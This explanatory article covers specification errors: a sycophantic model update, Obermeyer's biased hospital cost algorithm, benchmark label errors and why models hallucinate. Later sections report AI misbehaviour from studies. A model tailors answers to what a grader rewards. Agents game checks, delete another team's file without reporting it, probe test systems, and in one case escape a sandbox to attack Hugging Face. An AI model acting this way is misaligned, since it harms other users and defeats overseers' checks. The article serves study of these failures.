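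Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

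The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

The episode was a specification error, though Willison (2025) called it an "AI personality bug". OpenAI's Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but training follows reward signals, and those encouraged it.

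Later research explains why a trial with users is a poor test for this fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the study's experiments, which had 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. A company that asks users which version they prefer may therefore pick the one that gives worse advice.

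Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning may not reveal these habits either. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers had noticed this weakness of test scores well before chatbots became popular. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models with nearly equal scores that behave differently in use. The procedure does not favor the models that behave well, so arbitrary details determine which one the developers get.

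One of their examples is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast each infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If the data show a rate of 0.2, a β of 0.3 and a D of 10 days fit perfectly, but so do a β of 1.2 and a D of 1 day. The standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and only about 1.5% in the second. Early data are not enough to tell which is right, so the answer a program returns can depend on the value of D from which it starts searching.

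The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Ten models for detecting eye disease also performed similarly on photographs from familiar types of camera, but varied more on a type that was missing from their training data.

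Work on language models has since confirmed the pattern. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds agree less about rare words than about common ones. Larger models grow more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never do. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts that get past a small model's safety training depend much more on the particular training run than on the data. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to test it again, even if the data and method are the same.

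### Patterns that people cannot see

Training can also leave a model dependent on patterns that no person would notice. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph of a dog, altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the classifiers were using real information. Many researchers had regarded these errors as flukes of high-dimensional data or of too few training examples.

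Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then changed its label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When the new labels were random, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When all pictures of a class were given the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, it was still right 43.7% of the time. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

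On this account, the classifier does what its makers specified. They asked for accuracy and did not require it to use only patterns that people can see. Makers can add this requirement by training on altered pictures, but this takes more computation and often lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and say that researchers still have no consensus. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature then slightly disturbs the others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to "cat", but together they add 0.5, which may be enough to change the answer.

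In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to interference between features. Gorton and Lewis think their account can explain the CIFAR-10 result too, because the alterations would combine fragments of features useful for recognising cats. If they are right, vulnerability comes from packing many features into a limited network, and a more robust network of the same size could hold fewer features.

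### Whether audits can find such habits before release

Overuse of a particular word is easy to find once someone looks for it. Juzek and Ward's program compared all the words used by the two versions of Llama, so they did not need to know in advance which words to look for. A similar comparison between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor could probably have flagged "goblin" before the launch, given enough text. It would also have flagged harmless words, so someone would still have had to decide which increases mattered. Juzek and Ward's list, for example, includes "radar" and "theanine", which raters are unlikely to have favoured. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November 2025 and saw no great cause for concern.

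Flattery is harder to count because the same sentence can be deserved praise in one conversation and harmful in another. An audit has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics or sycophancy for the newest models. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything and that some problems show up only when many people use a model.

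Training on people's approval may also make the remaining errors harder to see. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that carry out safety research. Reviewers mark down the mistakes they notice, so training makes those mistakes rarer, and the ones that remain are disproportionately those that reviewers miss. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. The flattering update, which users rated well, is consistent with it.

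Another difficulty arises if a model's behaviour depends on what the grader appears to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model late in its training. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

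To measure this tendency, the researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies write code in different styles, each following its supposed grader, the model is sensitive to what it believes earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The sensitivity tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In the late version, whether the model kept a promise also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

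A model like this could do well in an audit and behave differently when it expects no grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models during training as well as afterwards. Early checks can also catch habits that nobody is hiding, such as the goblins. If OpenAI had counted the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data before training began, it could have removed them instead of instructing the finished model not to mention creatures such as pigeons.

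## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the people who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

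The cause was a specification error, like the reward that favoured goblins, and not a bug. The algorithm was good at predicting how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, but the hospital wanted to know who was ill. The error affected who received medical help.

### Why cost stood in for need

Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra-care programmes. To predict need, a developer has to express it as a number. There is no single agreed measure of illness, but there is one of cost, which insurers already record in their claims data. Cost looked like a reasonable proxy because sicker people usually cost more to treat and the programmes are partly meant to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. By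 industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total spending in the next year. Its makers had deliberately left out race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

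### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. They compared each score with the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe illnesses at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure.

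The researchers simulated a correction to see how this affected selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm produced these results because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

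Comparing average spending would not have revealed the gap. Black patients' care cost more on average than White patients' ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because Black patients had more illnesses (an average of 1.9 against 1.2).

### Why accuracy tests could not reveal the error

People usually test a predictor by comparing its predictions with what later happened. By that standard, the algorithm was accurate and fair. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

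The general problem can be written in one line. Let *Y* be the quantity someone wants, *Z* the proxy that the data record, and *f* the model's prediction, all in the same units. For every patient,

*f* − *Y* = (*f* − *Z*) + (*Z* − *Y*).

Training reduces *f* − *Z*, and testing against recorded costs measures it. No change to the model can affect *Z* − *Y*, because *f* is not part of that difference.

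In an invented example, full treatment of one chronic condition costs $2,000 a year, and *Y* is what a patient's full treatment would cost. Half of all patients live near a clinic and get full treatment. The other half live far away and get three quarters of it. One model uses only the number of conditions, so it predicts the average cost for that number. A second model also uses the distance to the clinic.

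| | Anna, lives near | Ben, lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Need (*Y*) | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Recorded cost (*Z*) | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| Prediction without distance | $7,000 | $8,750 |
| Prediction with distance | $8,000 | $7,500 |

Without distance, the model mispredicts both patients' costs but correctly ranks Ben first. Adding distance makes both cost predictions exact, but the only place then goes to Anna. The error in predicting Ben's cost falls from $1,250 to zero, while the error in estimating his need doubles from $1,250 to $2,500.

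Adding information can therefore make a model better at its stated task and worse at the intended one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the hospital algorithm to study how the choice of inputs matters. The example also shows why leaving out race is not enough. Neither model uses Ben's race as an input, but distance or a history of low bills can carry the same information.

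Some gaps between *Y* and *Z* do less damage than this one. Write b(*x*) for the average of *Z* − *Y* among patients with the same inputs *x*. With enough data and a rich enough family of rules, the prediction of a model trained on *Z* approaches the average *Y* for those patients plus b(*x*). If billing clerks made random mistakes that were as often too high as too low, b(*x*) would be zero and more data would average the mistakes out. Ben's bills are too low for a reason that applies to everyone like him, so the model learns to predict less illness than these patients have.

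### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same hospital's data, using the same method and again excluding race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then looked at the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%.

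| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor does best on its own label, but the differences are modest, and a developer could defend any of the three. The group's racial make-up changes much more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling. Choosing by illness is less useful to a hospital that wants to save money, since its programme would then cover 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

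Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each group with similar scores would have made it 26.9%.

### What the vendor and the authorities did

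The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the label combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, who were unpaid, began working with the manufacturer on a version for general use.

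The study did not name the product, but the press soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, the company replied that the study had confirmed its model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the regulators were objecting to the use of cost itself.

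The company also said that hospitals should consider the score alongside many other things, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes an industry analyst who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. That is a fair question about a study of one hospital, but the manufacturer's own national test found the same bias in the scores. The analyst added that the product was a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence. A handwritten rule for predicting cost would have the same flaw.

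New York's letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and the five largest health insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms (*Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*, Becker's Hospital Review). In 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health algorithms that use race or ethnicity. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes that request and gives the example of a kidney function formula with an adjustment for race that makes Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay a transplant.

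Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that extended the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule also gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

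The kidney formula is an obvious target for such a search. The cost algorithm is less obvious because it used age and sex but not race, and its fault was in the label. A hospital that checked only the inputs could comply with the duty to search and miss the problem, although the general ban would still apply.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The costs in the hospital data were recorded correctly, but cost was the wrong measure of illness. A label can also be false, as when someone tags a photograph of a wolf as a husky. In that case, *Y* is the true answer and *Z* is the recorded one. Such mistakes are common even in the test sets that researchers use to compare models.

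Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten well-known test sets were wrong. For the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimate was at least 6%. They used a program to flag suspicious labels, which people then checked.

Later audits found errors in tests for language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. In virology, the figure was 57%. Harder exams can have higher error rates because fewer people can check the answers. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that published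 research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists.

If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it has seen the test or learned from data with the same faults. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may mean a less accurate model. Paying experts to recheck the answers is an uncontroversial remedy for most of these errors, but the choice of a proxy for health has no such remedy.

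### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Unlike a cost model, an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions, can find and exploit gaps like the one between cost and illness. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Here *Z* is whether the check passes and *Y* is whether the agent did the work.

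Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published figure for each of 20 models is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range:

- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs.
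- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%.
- Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with freely available weights from 16.6% to 44.1%.
- xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The deletion increased free space, as the task required, but nobody wanted the agent to do that by deleting a file still in use.

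The ranking is less precise than the decimals suggest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the leader's or to that of the best Gemini 4 model. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be due to chance. The same scenarios produced rates of both 0.8% and 62.8%, so the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model as well as on how well the task is written.

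Measured rates also depend on what the tester can detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of its own evaluations for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

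These shortcuts can do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Where a better specification runs out

Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases fixable, and the 84% reduction supports this. The algorithm's makers could have avoided much of the error with little extra work, because the claims data it already used included diagnoses. But the hospital's task also shows how hard it is to write a complete specification, so wrong targets are not just a result of carelessness.

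The improved label, a count of chronic conditions, includes only diagnosed conditions, and a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. The count would then be too low for some of the same patients whose costs were too low to reflect how sick they were. A simple count also gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure. Weighting the conditions, or combining health with cost as the manufacturer did, requires someone to decide how much each should count. A hospital that keeps part of any savings may choose different weights than its patients would.

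The hospital ultimately wants to know who would benefit from the programme, and even a perfect measure of illness would not show this. A patient's benefit is the difference between their health with the extra care and their health without it. A patient with five conditions might do equally badly either way, while one with three might avoid a stay in hospital because a nurse noticed a wrong dose. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so no database contains the right label. Hospitals could assign places at random and compare the results, but this would only give average benefits for groups, and some people who needed the care would go without it during the trial.

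Some requirements also conflict. As long as less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, a score that predicts both groups' costs equally accurately will underestimate Black patients' illness. Someone has to decide which kind of accuracy matters more before a specification can state it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend involving the people an algorithm affects, and argue that some problems call for changing the underlying system instead of automating its decisions.

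Rules for agents are hard to write because the author has to foresee what they should forbid. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passed by finding a hidden piece of text. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Many had searched the internet for published solutions.

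Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the better specification helped. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the test. Blocking internet access and keeping the answers out of reach would prevent these shortcuts even if the models ignored their instructions, but the designers would still have to anticipate every other way to cheat. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm only the statement as written, which may not be what its writer meant.

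A developer who cannot write a complete specification can still test a model against something other than the target it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's error by comparing its scores with blood tests and diagnoses. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product, because they lack the scores, the medical records or both. The manufacturer had data on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias after the researchers pointed it out. Until then, patients missed out on extra care because of the error, often without knowing that an algorithm had scored them.

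## Invented facts: why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In November 2025, three chatbots gave different meanings for the abbreviation PGGB: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and no chatbot gave "I don't know" as its answer.

The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that explains such errors in two steps. First, a model has to guess at facts missing from its training data, even if every sentence in the data is true. Second, the tests developers use to compare models give more credit for a guess than for an admission of ignorance. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala,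 is at Georgia Tech.

### Learning to continue text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the model's probability for a whole text *x*, written p̂(*x*). Training lowers the average of −log p̂(*x*) over the training texts. This quantity is 0.7 for a text with a probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. The model therefore does well if it gives high probabilities to the kind of text people write.

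These texts are not labelled true or false, and labels would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two tasks. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no algorithm could learn to predict them, because nothing in a photograph reveals the date. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but most people's birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn.

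Pretraining also tends to make a model calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of this for language models, which concerns the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If these texts make up 80% of what people write but only 70% of what the model writes, the calibration gap, δ, is 10 percentage points.

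Training closes such a gap because the average loss would fall if the probabilities of all these texts were multiplied by a factor slightly above 1 and the others were lowered to compensate. At a factor of 1, the rate at which the loss changes with the factor has a magnitude of exactly δ. So if no small change to a model can reduce its loss, its gap is zero.

### From writing statements to judging them

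The paper's main theorem links the errors a model makes when it writes to the errors it would make as a judge of other people's statements. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from real text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if p̂(*x*) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 then says:

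err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is the calibration gap at the threshold 1/|E|.

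In an invented example, people write only about the birthdays of 100 people, each mentioned equally often. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The training data happen to cover 80 people. The model learns those 80 birthdays perfectly and, for each of the other 20 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

As a judge, this model accepts the 80 statements it has seen. Every statement about the other 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. It misjudges 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 10%. The calibration gap is zero, because the 80 accepted statements make up 80% of both the real text and the model's output. By the theorem, the model's error rate is therefore at least 2 × 10% − 100/36,400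 = 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right one time in 365.

The proof considers the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The true statements that the model rejects fall below the threshold and make up some share of real text. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability equal to its share of real text. The true statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because the model gives each one at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false statements.

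A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows for this because such a model puts all its probability on a text that people seldom write, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining does not produce such a model because it would be very bad at predicting text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the theorem, Vempala (2025) cites an OpenAI report in which a pretrained model was very well calibrated, and later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration.

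### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because knowing other people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

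The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts do not appear at all. The model need not be wrong about the facts that appear once, since it may have memorised them. This method of estimating the "missing mass" goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people mentioned in no other statement. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 mentions the same person. A new statement from the same source should therefore concern an unseen person about 20% of the time.

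The dates of unseen people are independent of everything in the data. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore treats them as if someone drew them at random after training had ended. No training method can then do better than chance on them. With *N* training examples and at least 364 wrong answers to each question, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

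err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If the singleton rate is 20% and there is no calibration gap, the error rate must be at least 18.0% with a hundred million examples, but only at least 7.7% with a million. The simple rule therefore works only for a large collection. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would almost certainly stay below 20.1% with a hundred million examples, so the 18.0% bound could not be raised much.

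The bound already accounts for training texts that include "I don't know" as an answer. A calibrated model learns to decline a question about as often as people do and guesses the rest of the time, whether or not the answer was in its training data.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that people write each fact in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which are messier, to increase the error rate. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). According to the *Nature* paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

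### Capitals, book references and letters

Training data mention the capital of every country many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero and the bound does not require any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

References to books and articles should be similar. Authors publicise their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, in announcements and in other people's bibliographies. Yet models have often invented references. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so these errors do not contradict it, but singletons cannot explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the cause could be approximation error, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

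A clear example of approximation error is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two. Say it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options, it is wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it was trained on.

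*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Counting letters is hard for language models because they receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word and reliably gets the right answer. A better model can therefore avoid this kind of error, but it still cannot work out someone's birthday if nobody wrote it down.

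### Why later training leaves the guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful and truthful answers. This reduces hallucinations, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why it could not eliminate them, since a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain largely to how developers measure progress.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and even guessing a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench,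 may score "I don't know" lower than an otherwise fair answer with factual errors, giving the first 3 or 4 points out of 10 and the second 5 or 6.

Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by accuracy scores, which serve as a proxy for usefulness but favour models that guess. These scores can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

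The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first comparison only because it had abstained instead of guessing.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average if it answers. This is positive only if *p* is greater than

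*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

For a model that is 40% sure of its answer, the rule works out as follows.

| Penalty *L* | Required confidence *t* | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.1 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | Abstain |

The choice between answering and abstaining changes when the penalty for an error is two thirds of a point. Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error.

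Some national exams in India penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose that developers also state the penalty in the question, which the paper calls an "open rubric". They want this done in the tests developers already use, because a separate hallucination test has little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does better when the penalty is high, and one that often guesses does better when it is low. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The 2025 version of the paper calls this ability behavioural calibration.

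It differs from calibration in the usual sense, which concerns the confidence a model reports. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignored the warnings would still be misinformed every time.

### What happened when the questions stated the penalty

In February 2026, the researchers tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. If not, it says it doesn't know.

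Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the method, then with it. With a penalty of 1, this average is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Hidden scoring, no penalty | Hidden scoring, penalty 1 | Stated scoring, no penalty | Stated scoring, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
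| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns together give the error rates. With the method, GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, and its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy, the first column, would reject the method for all four models, although it helps every model in the other three columns.

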